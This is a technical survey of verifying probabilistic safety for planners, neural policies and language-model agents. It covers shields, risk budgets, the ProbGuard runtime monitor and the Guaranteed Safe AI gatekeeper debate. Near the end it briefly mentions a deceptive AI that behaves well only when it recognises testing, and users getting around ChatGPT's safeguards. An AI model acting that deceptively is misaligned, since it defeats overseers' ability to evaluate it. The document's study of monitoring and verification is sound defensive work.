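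In one of their examples, the user chooses between two actions. The first leads to each of two failures with probability 0.005. The second leads to them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. The requirement limits the chance that two independent runs with the same choice end in the same failure. This chance is p₁² + p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two failures. If the limit is 0.0001, both actions meet it, with values of 0.00005 and 0.000082.

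Separate queries about the two failures give p₁ ≤ 0.009 and p₂ ≤ 0.005. These bounds allow p₁² + p₂² to be as large as 0.000106, so they do not prove the requirement. A single query about the sum gives p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.01. This proves the requirement, because p₁² + p₂² can then be at most 0.01² = 0.0001.

To choose the weights automatically, the method compares the highest weighted sum that earlier answers still allow with the highest that the requirement permits. It picks the weights for which the difference is largest, relative to a chosen unit of measurement. An earlier rule by Watanabe and Unno measures the difference as an ordinary distance. In the example, the method using this rule queries each failure separately and then uses weights in the ratio 9 to 5, which completes the proof. Bao and colleagues add two rules that are typically easier to compute, and report that these make verification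 faster.

The method could also use a model estimated from samples, since it needs only a valid upper bound for each query. If all the transition intervals are simultaneously correct with 99% confidence, then all the bounds are valid with the same confidence, however many queries the method makes. But an engineer cannot use the method to determine where to collect more samples.

### Dependent samples and different conditions

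The Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes independent trials. Suppose an engineer makes 100 test runs on each of ten days and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the failure probability is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. But if each day's weather determines the outcome of every run that day, there are only ten independent trials, and the engineer can conclude only that fewer than 37% of days have weather that causes failures, at the same confidence level.

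The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which Starre and colleagues used for dependent samples, does not solve this problem. It requires deviations from the long-run failure rate to average zero given the earlier results. They do not if bad weather persists, because a failure in one run then makes a failure in the next more likely. Counting each day as one trial is safer, as long as the days are independent.

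Dependence between steps can also make the plan wrong even when every estimated probability is right. Suppose a drone meets a gust in 10% of steps and crashes if it meets gusts in two consecutive steps. A model with independent noise gives a 1% chance of gusts in both steps of any consecutive pair. If each gust lasts for many steps, the chance is close to 10%. Nazeri and colleagues list the assumption of independent, additive noise among the main limitations of their method. The designer can sometimes restore independence by adding the current wind to the state, but this enlarges the model and requires samples of how the wind changes.

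Samples from calm weather do not support a guarantee for a storm, no matter how many there are. In the drone experiment, the planner produced a short, narrow route from low-turbulence samples and a longer, safer one from high-turbulence samples. If a designer collected samples in calm air and then flew the drone in a storm, it would follow the narrow route, with a confidence level that applies only to calm air.

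If the designer can put a bound on how much the conditions differ, they can widen the intervals to cover the difference. For instance, if no probability changes by more than one percentage point, an upper limit of 0.46% becomes 1.46%. The bound has to come from other evidence, such as weather records from the place where the drone will fly.

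## Experiments with learned policies

In the methods so far, the planner either computes the policy from the abstract model or trains skills to fit that model. Many agents instead learn a single policy by trial and error in the full environment and store it as a neural network, with thousands of parameters that nobody can check by reading them. The designer can still use an abstraction to support a guarantee for such an agent, either by bounding the trained network's probability of failure or by computing a shield that blocks its riskier actions.

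### Dividing states by what the network does

One of the controllers in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* balances a pole, and its state consists of the pole's angle and speed. At each step the network picks a rotational force, and with probability 0.2 a fault makes the system apply it twice. Otherwise the dynamics are deterministic. An abstract state is a box, which combines a range of angles with a range of speeds. The algorithm, MOSAIC, builds the abstract model in three steps:

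1. Split each box until the network picks the same action everywhere in each piece. To test a piece, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks action a and positive elsewhere. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on this output over the piece. If both have the same sign, the test for a is settled. Otherwise MOSAIC halves the piece and tests again.
2. For each piece, compute one box that contains every state the system can reach if the action works normally, and another for the case in which the system applies it twice.
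3. Continue from the new boxes until the horizon. A box that contains any failure state counts as a failure.

In the resulting MDP, a chooser picks a piece of the current box, and faults occur at random. As in a quotient, the highest failure probability the chooser can produce is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

The bound can be far too high, because a box often contains states that the system cannot reach. Suppose the pole's speed increases with its angle. The reachable states form a thin diagonal strip, but the box around it also contains large angles with low speeds and small angles with high speeds. Some of these extra states may lead to failure, and the next step of the analysis includes all of them as starting states.

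The 2020 tests used this pole and a cart with a pole on top, which has four state variables. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons and fewer than 10,000 parameters. With a horizon of seven steps, the abstract model of the pole had about 160,000 states, which 50 rounds of refinement increased to about 225,000. The model of the cart had about 75,000. The computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pole and 30 minutes for the cart. For part of the pole's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0, which proves that the network cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with faults.

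### Policies that choose at random

Some training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the construction to such policies. The network computes a score z for each action, and the action's probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all actions. For each region of states, an optimization program finds each action's lowest and highest scores.

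Suppose the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 in some region, and the score for accelerating between 0 and 1. The probability of braking is lowest when braking has its lowest score and accelerating has its highest, which gives e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. The abstract model is therefore an interval MDP. The interval from 0.5 to 0.88 may be wider than necessary, because the region may not contain a state with both extreme scores.

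Bacci and Parker split each region until no action's probability can vary by more than a chosen spread. They also replaced boxes with octagons, whose diagonal sides fit a diagonal strip better. To save time, they could reuse an earlier abstract state if it completely contained a new one. In one test, a car followed another car for seven steps without overtaking it. Some of the results were:

| Shape | Allowed spread | Reuse of earlier states | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Time (minutes) |
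|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagon | 0.5 | Yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Box | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Box | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagon | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

Every bound in the table is valid, so the true failure probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high. The soundness theorem applies to both bounds, so only running the method could reveal the difference. In another test, a paddle had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Using boxes with reuse gave a bound of 0.63, while using octagons took about the same time and showed that failure was impossible.

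These networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the environments had at most four variables. The horizons were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. For an inverted pendulum, the horizon was six steps, with a bound of 0.057. Six steps cover only 0.6 seconds if the controller acts ten times per second.

### Verification without a time limit

More recent work can handle an unbounded horizon, at least for systems whose variables are integers. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, such as "at most three blocks are on the table". The list initially contains only the condition that defines an unsafe state. A solver then determines which transitions between groups are possible when the network chooses the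 action.

If the abstract model's failure probability is within the threshold, the network is safe. Otherwise the method uses counterexample-guided refinement, as the PASS tool does. The abstract paths to failure may not show a real violation, for one of three reasons:

- The system cannot follow one of the paths, whatever the network does.
- The system could follow the path, but only if the network picked a different action.
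- Each path is possible, but the paths begin in different concrete start states, so their probabilities cannot be added.

In each case the method adds conditions to the list and tries again. If it finds no such reason, it has proved the network unsafe. It can also compute lower and upper bounds on the failure probability by repeating this for different thresholds. Bacci and Parker's method guarantees only an upper bound, so a high bound may come from either a bad policy or a bad abstraction.

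The benchmarks were a block-stacking task, a sliding-tile puzzle and a transport task, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons per network. The bounds cover the worst start state and the worst outcome of any choice that the model leaves open. These are some of the results for block-stacking policies that ignore the cost of moves:

| Blocks | Neurons per hidden layer | Bounds on failure | Time |
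|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |

The method finished analysing 16 of the 32 policies within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, with gaps of at most 0.05 between the bounds. Ten of these had a failure probability of at least 0.95. None of the 16 had an upper bound below 0.19, but the lower bounds show that this was mainly due to the policies themselves. For ten of the unfinished cases, including all four transport policies, the method established only that the failure probability was between 0.1 and 1.

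A threshold closer to the true failure probability can take longer to check. For one four-block policy with a failure probability of about 0.27, Vinzent and colleagues needed 399 seconds to prove that this probability was at most 0.5 and 805 seconds to prove that it was at most 0.3. They also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. These checkers solved only one instance, using one configuration of Storm. Methods built for neural networks are therefore an advance, although they can still handle only small networks.

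### How acceptable risks add up

A shield checks each action that the network proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. This requires no analysis of the network, so the network's size does not matter, and the guarantee can cover every policy the agent might learn, even during training. The size of the model from which the designer computes the shield limits the method.

To build a classical shield, the designer computes, for each state, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. The shield then allows only actions that do not increase this minimum. If the agent can avoid the forbidden states with certainty, the shield guarantees that it does. But the shield also blocks any action with even a tiny avoidable risk, which can leave the agent with almost no useful actions.

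*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why the rule cannot be relaxed simply by allowing any action that increases the risk by no more than a set amount. In one of its examples, an agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or a risky one that causes a crash with probability 0.1. At the third, the agent crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The total crash probability must be at most 0.2.

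One risky action gives a total crash probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is acceptable. Suppose a shield allows any action that keeps the risk from the current state onwards below 0.2, assuming the agent behaves safely afterwards. It allows the risky action at the first stage. If the agent survives, the same calculation at the second stage gives 0.19 again, so the shield allows the second risky action too. An agent that takes both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

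The error comes from ignoring the risk the agent has already taken. That risk still counts after the agent survives the first stage, because the requirement covers all runs, including those that ended there. The excess can be much larger over a long run. If a shield allows a 1% risk at each of 50 steps, the total risk can reach 39%.

### Why a perfect shield cannot exist

Remembering the history helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that it cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent enters the left or right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the total crash probability must be at most 0.5. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit exactly, but a policy that crashes in both has a crash probability of 1.

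When the agent proposes the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it allows the policy that always crashes. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice, not the whole policy.

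An optimistic shield is computed as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible wherever its run did not go, and a pessimistic shield as if it had behaved as dangerously as possible. In the three-stage example, suppose the agent first tosses a fair coin to choose between the risky and safe actions. With the safest behaviour afterwards, its total risk is 0.145, so the optimistic shield allows the toss. With the most dangerous behaviour, the risk is 0.2305, so the pessimistic shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield guarantees safety but interferes with many safe policies. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it may allow an unsafe one, and in the two-room example it allows both dangerous actions.

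A compromise is to decide in advance which risks to allow. Heck and colleagues start with the classical shield and go through a log of recorded choices one at a time. They add a choice to the shield only if every policy the enlarged shield allows would still meet the threshold. In the two-room example, if the dangerous action in the left room comes first in the log, the shield will allow it there and never in the right room. The order of the log therefore affects which behaviour the agent can keep.

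The shield can also grow to allow more actions between an operating agent's runs, but updating it during a run can break the guarantee. For example, an immediate update could allow the dangerous action in whichever room the agent enters, left or right. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but an agent under this update rule can crash in every run.

The experiments compared the shields on four environments. These are the results for agents that ignore safety when maximizing reward, with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of failure. Each cell for a shield gives the failure probability and the share of actions allowed:

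| Environment | States | Failure without a shield | Classical shield | Step-by-step limit | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 91% |
| Small drone task | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone task | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

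In the second and third rows, the step-by-step limit blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the threshold. Across all agents and thresholds in the main comparison, the agent exceeded the threshold with this shield in 12 of 36 cases. On the large drone task, this shield was safer and less restrictive than the shield built from a log, but its construction does not guarantee this in advance.

On the small drone task, a safe shield that remembered the history allowed 66% of the actions, compared with 24% for one that used only the current state. Remembering the history requires moderate computing resources. The shields used less than 500 megabytes, and even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second. In most cases, about 40,000 construction steps were enough to come close to the highest share of allowed actions.

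The share of allowed actions does not measure how much reward the agent loses because of the shield. A shield that blocks one action in a hundred may block the only action that completes a delivery. Heck and colleagues compute their shields from the full MDP and leave the use of a smaller safety model to future work.

### Carrying a risk budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes the shield from a smaller model. This safety abstraction keeps the facts that matter for the requirement and can drop others, such as the number of parcels a drone has delivered. The agent still chooses its actions using the full state.

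The agent also carries a budget, the probability of failure it is still allowed. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The shield allows this choice if the average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the risk that the agent can guarantee not to exceed from that state, and a failure state's budget must be 1.

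In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first risky action, the risk of a crash uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This leaves 0.1 for the 90% of runs that continue, so the budget at the second stage is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. A second risky action would need 0.19, so the shield lets the agent take it with a probability of only about 0.12, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. If the agent had chosen the safe action first, its budget would still be 0.2 and it could take the second risky action every time.

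The budget also resolves the conflict in the two-room example. The agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before chance picks a room. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. Every safe policy can therefore run under some division. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent now has to reveal something about its plans for the room it does not enter.

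The second part of the method handles unknown transition probabilities by calculating a Clopper-Pearson interval for each one from samples. The shield then checks the budget against the worst values in these intervals. Suppose each risk in the three-stage example is actually 0.1, but the samples only give an upper bound of 0.13. A single risky action could then lead to a total risk of 1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.243. The shield would let the agent take that action at the first stage at most about 62% of the time, although always taking it would in fact be safe.

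Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the requirement if the ranges contain the true probabilities. If the ranges contain them with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds with the same confidence for all these policies together, including those the agent tries during training. They also prove that an agent following an allowed policy always has an allowed way to continue.

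A further theorem bounds how much reward the agent can lose. It requires the stronger condition that the sequence of abstract states and actions determines the sequence of full states. Without this condition, a good policy might behave differently in two states that look the same in the safety abstraction, and the shield could not confirm that the policy was safe.

The reward bound can be very weak. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the true transition probabilities and any that the learned model allows. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the safest policy exceeds the required probability by 0.05. Even if every other source of error is zero, η = 0.001 only limits the loss to about 90% of the full range of possible returns. With η = 0.00001, the limit is about 9%. The safety guarantee does not depend on this bound.

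In practice the loss was much smaller once there was enough data. The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. With few samples, the robust shields lowered the reward, and on a slippery version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to build a shield. As the number of samples grew, the reward approached that of a shield computed from the true probabilities. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

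The measured success rates are weaker evidence than the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. Even if all 15 episodes succeed, the failure probability could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. The experiments are more informative about reward, because the theorem bounds it only loosely.

### Learning inside a verified plan

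A designer can also restrict the agent to a plan rather than check each action. In assured reinforcement learning, which Mason and colleagues introduced in 2017, the designer writes a small abstract MDP of the task, and a probabilistic model checker finds an abstract policy that satisfies the requirement. The agent then learns in the full environment but can explore only behaviour that fits this policy. For example, the abstract policy might fix the order in which a robot visits rooms, while learning determines how it moves within each room. As with chained skills, the guarantee depends on whether the learned behaviour matches the abstract transitions.

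Learning cannot fix a plan based on a wrong abstract model. Suppose the verified route has five doorways, and the model gives each a collision risk of 0.02. The predicted chance of crossing all five safely is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, which meets a threshold of 0.9. If the real risk is 0.04 even after training, the chance is only 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.815. A longer route without doorways might be safe, but the agent never tries it because the plan does not allow it. If the model instead overestimates the risk, the model checker may reject a good route before learning begins.

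The designer can often find such an error in a simulator. If the collision risk at a doorway is 0.04 instead of the modeled 0.02, 1,000 crossings produce about 40 collisions instead of 20. After correcting the abstract model, the designer has to verify the plan again and may have to retrain the agent for a different route.

### When the agent misreads its state

A shield can also fail when the agent's estimate of its position is wrong. Bacci and Parker assume that the network receives the true state, and the ordinary shields above rely on the same assumption. But a robot with a camera has to estimate its position from an image, and an action that is safe at the estimated position may cause a crash at the real one.

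Conformal shielding replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states. The designer runs the perception network on labelled images not used in training and scores the true state of each image. The score is high when the network gives that state a low probability. With 999 images, the designer takes the 990th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true state with probability at least 0.99. The shield then allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set.

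This protects the agent at a single step, but the risk of perception errors accumulates over time, just as the risk from actions does. If each set misses the true state with probability at most 0.01, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps can be as high as 0.2. An engineer who has shown that the shield keeps the crash risk below 0.05 when every set is correct can therefore guarantee only that the total risk is below 0.25. To reduce the extra risk to 0.02, the engineer needs sets that each miss with probability at most 0.001. This requires at least 999 labelled images and usually makes the sets larger.

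Larger sets of states leave the agent with fewer actions. If the set contains one position with a wall on the left and another with a wall on the right, the shield may block both turns. The designer then needs a fallback, such as stopping, that is safe in every state the set might contain.

The 99% is also an average over images. If 5% of the images show rain, the sets could contain the true state for only 90% of the rainy images and still reach 99% overall. A robot that drives in rain for a whole run would then face ten times the stated error rate at every step. Calibrating separately on rainy images would fix this, as long as the designer knows that rain matters and has enough of them.

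## What the guarantee assumes about the real world

A robot that misreads its position can crash even though its shield is correct for the position it reports. Perception is one of four things that the methods so far take as given:

- The concrete model includes every state and transition that affects the outcome.
- The forbidden set contains everything the designer wants to avoid. A robot that never enters the loading bay can still block a fire exit.
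- The agent carries out the verified policy. A software update or a worn brake can change what it does.
- The agent can observe the state on which its policy depends.

Refining the abstraction cannot show that one of these assumptions is false, because it only brings the abstract model closer to the concrete one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the first assumption a requirement. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one whose world model covers all future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. The world model corresponds to the concrete model here, and the specification to the forbidden set and the threshold.

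### A hazard missing from the model

Suppose a warehouse robot takes 50 steps to reach its charging dock, and needs at least a 0.95 chance of getting there without entering the loading bay. In the designer's model, its chance is exactly 0.97. The model leaves out forklifts, which at each step have a 0.001 chance of pushing the robot into the bay. The chance that this never happens in 50 steps is 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951, so the robot's real chance of success is 0.97 × 0.951 ≈ 0.923. This is below the required 0.95, even though the proof about the model is correct.

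The missing hazard can also make the planner choose the wrong route. Suppose a longer route avoids the forklifts and succeeds with probability 0.96. The planner chooses the first route because its computed probability of 0.97 is higher, but only the longer route meets the threshold in the real warehouse.

One precaution is to add a transition from every state to failure, with an unknown probability of at most q. The guarantee then becomes 0.97 × (1 − q)⁵⁰, which stays above 0.95 as long as q is below about 0.00042, or one in 2,400 steps. The designer can check this limit in the real warehouse. If such events are independent and equally likely at every step, about 220 trips without one establish the limit with 99% confidence. This precaution is less useful for a robot that must stay safe forever, because any positive q then reduces the guarantee to 0, as with the leaking state.

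### Planning a satellite's orbit

*Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) applies an MDP to GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that has measured changes in Earth's gravity since 2018. Drag from the upper atmosphere slowly lowers their orbit, and they have little fuel to raise it.

The state consists of the altitude, the remaining fuel and the time since the last manoeuvre. The model divides the altitudes between 300 and 500 kilometres into 1,500 bands, each about 133 metres high, and the fuel into 500 levels. The plan starts in May 2018 at 490 kilometres with 5 kilograms of fuel. Each month until December 2029, the planner either does nothing or raises the orbit by one of several amounts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the satellites must never drop below 300 kilometres and must wait at least three months between manoeuvres. The paper gives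 no value for δ, so it sets no numerical threshold for the results.

The method first finds the policy with the highest expected scientific reward, ignoring the safety requirement, and then computes that policy's probability of staying safe. If the policy fails the check, the method does not find another one, even if a safe policy exists. The printed formula for the check also takes the maximum over all actions instead of following the chosen policy. In the two-route example, software using this formula would give the fast route a value of 0.72 instead of 0.6.

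Rommel and colleagues report that the probability of falling below 300 kilometres is nearly zero and that the final altitude exceeds 425 kilometres with probability 0.95. These results are hard to reconcile with the trajectories plotted in the same paper, some of which end below 300 kilometres. In the worst case, the fuel runs out in early 2025.

The way the model treats solar activity may explain the difference. Strong solar activity heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag. A solar cycle lasts about 11 years and may be strong, moderate or weak, but the model's state does not include this strength, so the transition formula averages over all three strengths every month, as if a new cycle began each time.

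As a simplified example, suppose a strong solar cycle has probability 0.25 and lowers the orbit by 2 kilometres a month, while any other cycle lowers it by 1. After 100 months without manoeuvres, a strong cycle brings the satellites from 490 to 290 kilometres, so the chance of a violation is 25%. If the strength were instead drawn independently each month, the orbit would fall by about 125 kilometres, and the chance of losing more than 190 would be practically zero. A model that treats the months as independent has the right probabilities for each month but omits the cycle strength that connects them. Adding that strength to the state would triple the number of states, and the planner would have to infer it from solar measurements.

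Rommel and colleagues list collision avoidance, orbit corrections, fuel leaks and uncertain thrust as hazards, but the model includes only uncertain thrust. They argue that leaks come mainly from the attitude control system, which runs every day, so raising the orbit has little effect on them. That is a reason to ignore leaks when comparing manoeuvres, but leaked fuel still can't be used later. A leak of 10 grams a month would waste about 1.4 of the original 5 kilograms by the end of 2029.

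Rommel and colleagues calculated all these results within the MDP they were checking, so the results cannot show how well it describes the satellites. Replanning from recent measurements corrects some past errors. Starting from early 2025, with 1.5 kilograms of fuel left, the planner computed new manoeuvres that again kept the orbit well above 300 kilometres. But the new plan depends on the same model of future drag.

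### Simulated and physical tests

Many of the experiments in earlier sections have the same limitation. Gracia and Lahijanian tested their vehicles in simulations of the same dynamics for which they had computed the guarantee, and Schmid and colleagues did the same with their quadcopter. Such tests can reveal a programming error, a loose bound or, as with the quadcopter, an unreliable estimate. They cannot reveal that the model omits something, such as a forklift, because the simulator omits it too.

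Tests on real machines can check a guarantee's assumptions about the real world. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software, which included the microkernel seL4 (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These attacks are informative because the testers were free to look for weaknesses that the designers had not modelled. However, the proofs concern the software and do not give a probability that the helicopter will land safely.

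### Modelling a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as which software tool to use next. It has no equations of motion for computing transition probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of such an agent.

Experts choose yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and the method counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In a household example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" end with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 0.17. A model checker then computes the probability that the agent never enters a state the experts marked as unsafe.

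Some possible transitions may not occur in the recordings, so the method adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. For example, with a constant of 1 and four possible transitions, one that never occurred in 184 observations gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. This is an estimate, not an upper limit; the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same data is about 2.5% at 99% confidence. The method adds nothing to the count of a transition that the experts wrongly rule out.

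The list of conditions can also hide a risk by leaving out something a rule depends on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the conditions cover the stove and the agent's location but not the time away, an agent that left nine minutes ago has the same abstract state as one that left ten seconds ago. The chain assigns both the same risk, which is the mistake that the merged state m caused.

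ProbGuard is a runtime monitor that estimates the probability of staying safe as the agent works and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

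A designer could also get an estimate before the agent starts by evaluating the chain at its initial state. This estimate would apply only to the recorded agent on similar tasks, because a new version of the language model, or even a different prompt, can change every transition probability. Wang and colleagues analyse how many samples are needed to learn the chain accurately, but collecting more samples from the old agent would not make the chain accurate for a new one.

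Some rules about an agent's permissions can be proved without probabilities. Suppose all requests to delete files go through a small program that refuses any request involving the backup folder. A proof that the program always refuses such requests holds however the language model behaves. The folder is protected only if the agent has no other way to reach it. The proof also covers only avoidance, since an agent that can't delete the backups may still fail to finish its task.

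### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend quantitative guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. They argue first that testers can find examples of unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

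Extensive tests can support a numerical claim, but only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as it drives in the same conditions. Even with that condition, this is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test. If other drivers later become more aggressive around autonomous cars, the result may no longer apply.

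A model that assumes today's driving habits would fail for the same reason. But the designer can model a wider range of driving habits and verify the car against all of them, while a road test covers only the behaviour that occurs during the test.

The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. This supports using mathematical models in engineering, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can write such a model for a general-purpose AI system, because the loads on a bridge are much easier to describe than everything the system might affect.

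The proposal requires only a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, not a proof that harm is impossible. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, made this point in an online reply to a critic who thought most proponents were promising failure rates of zero.

### Whether the world model can be good enough

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for open-ended settings. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists do not yet understand all human DNA and RNA, and that the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

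*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40. Interval MDPs rely on the same principle.

The disagreement is therefore about whether sound bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that they can. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

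Suppose an AI assistant must not persuade its user to do something harmful. A sound model has to include every way the user might react to each message. If the model allows a harmful reaction to every message, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 1 for any assistant that says anything. To lower the bound, the designer needs a limit on people's reactions that holds even for unusual people and untried messages. Such a limit seems much harder to establish than a limit on the strength of the wind, and Ammann's temperature example does not show how to establish one.

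The biological example has a better answer. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains in another comment that under the proposal for DNA synthesis machines, a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and a program called a gatekeeper would block all others. Software wouldn't have to predict which sequences are harmful, so the proof would concern the gatekeeper and the machine, not human biology.

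Omohundro agrees that verifying large language models directly is unlikely to be practical. Instead, the AI would have to submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. This limits what has to be verified, but the specification still has to be right. The board might approve a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, and the gatekeeper would block useful new sequences until the board had reviewed them. An approved list would also be little use for an assistant that constantly writes new sentences.

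Hatfield-Dodds complains that proponents talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. That is a fair criticism of the broad proposal. Ammann makes the narrower claim that the approach deserves serious investment, and says it may not succeed or solve every risk from AI.

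He also argues that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if its designers believed they had a guarantee. This argument is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and, when they don't match, disables the AI or switches to a trusted backup. In the warehouse, such a monitor would act too late to save the first robot that a forklift pushes into the loading bay, but it could stop the rest of the fleet.

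### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple first directed, was meant to test the idea in practice. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled funding for a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that team went towards tools for building mathematical models and checking proofs about them.

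The programme has also moved away from physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first projects on physical applications will finish as planned, but a second round will not go ahead. The £59 million programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In May 2026, Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

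ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the need for earlier results, not to a failed attempt to build world models. The new direction therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but the programme will produce less evidence about physical settings. Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because software follows written rules. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though he says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

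Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy networks, transport and medical devices. She expects AI agents to take over much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions the proofs depend on.
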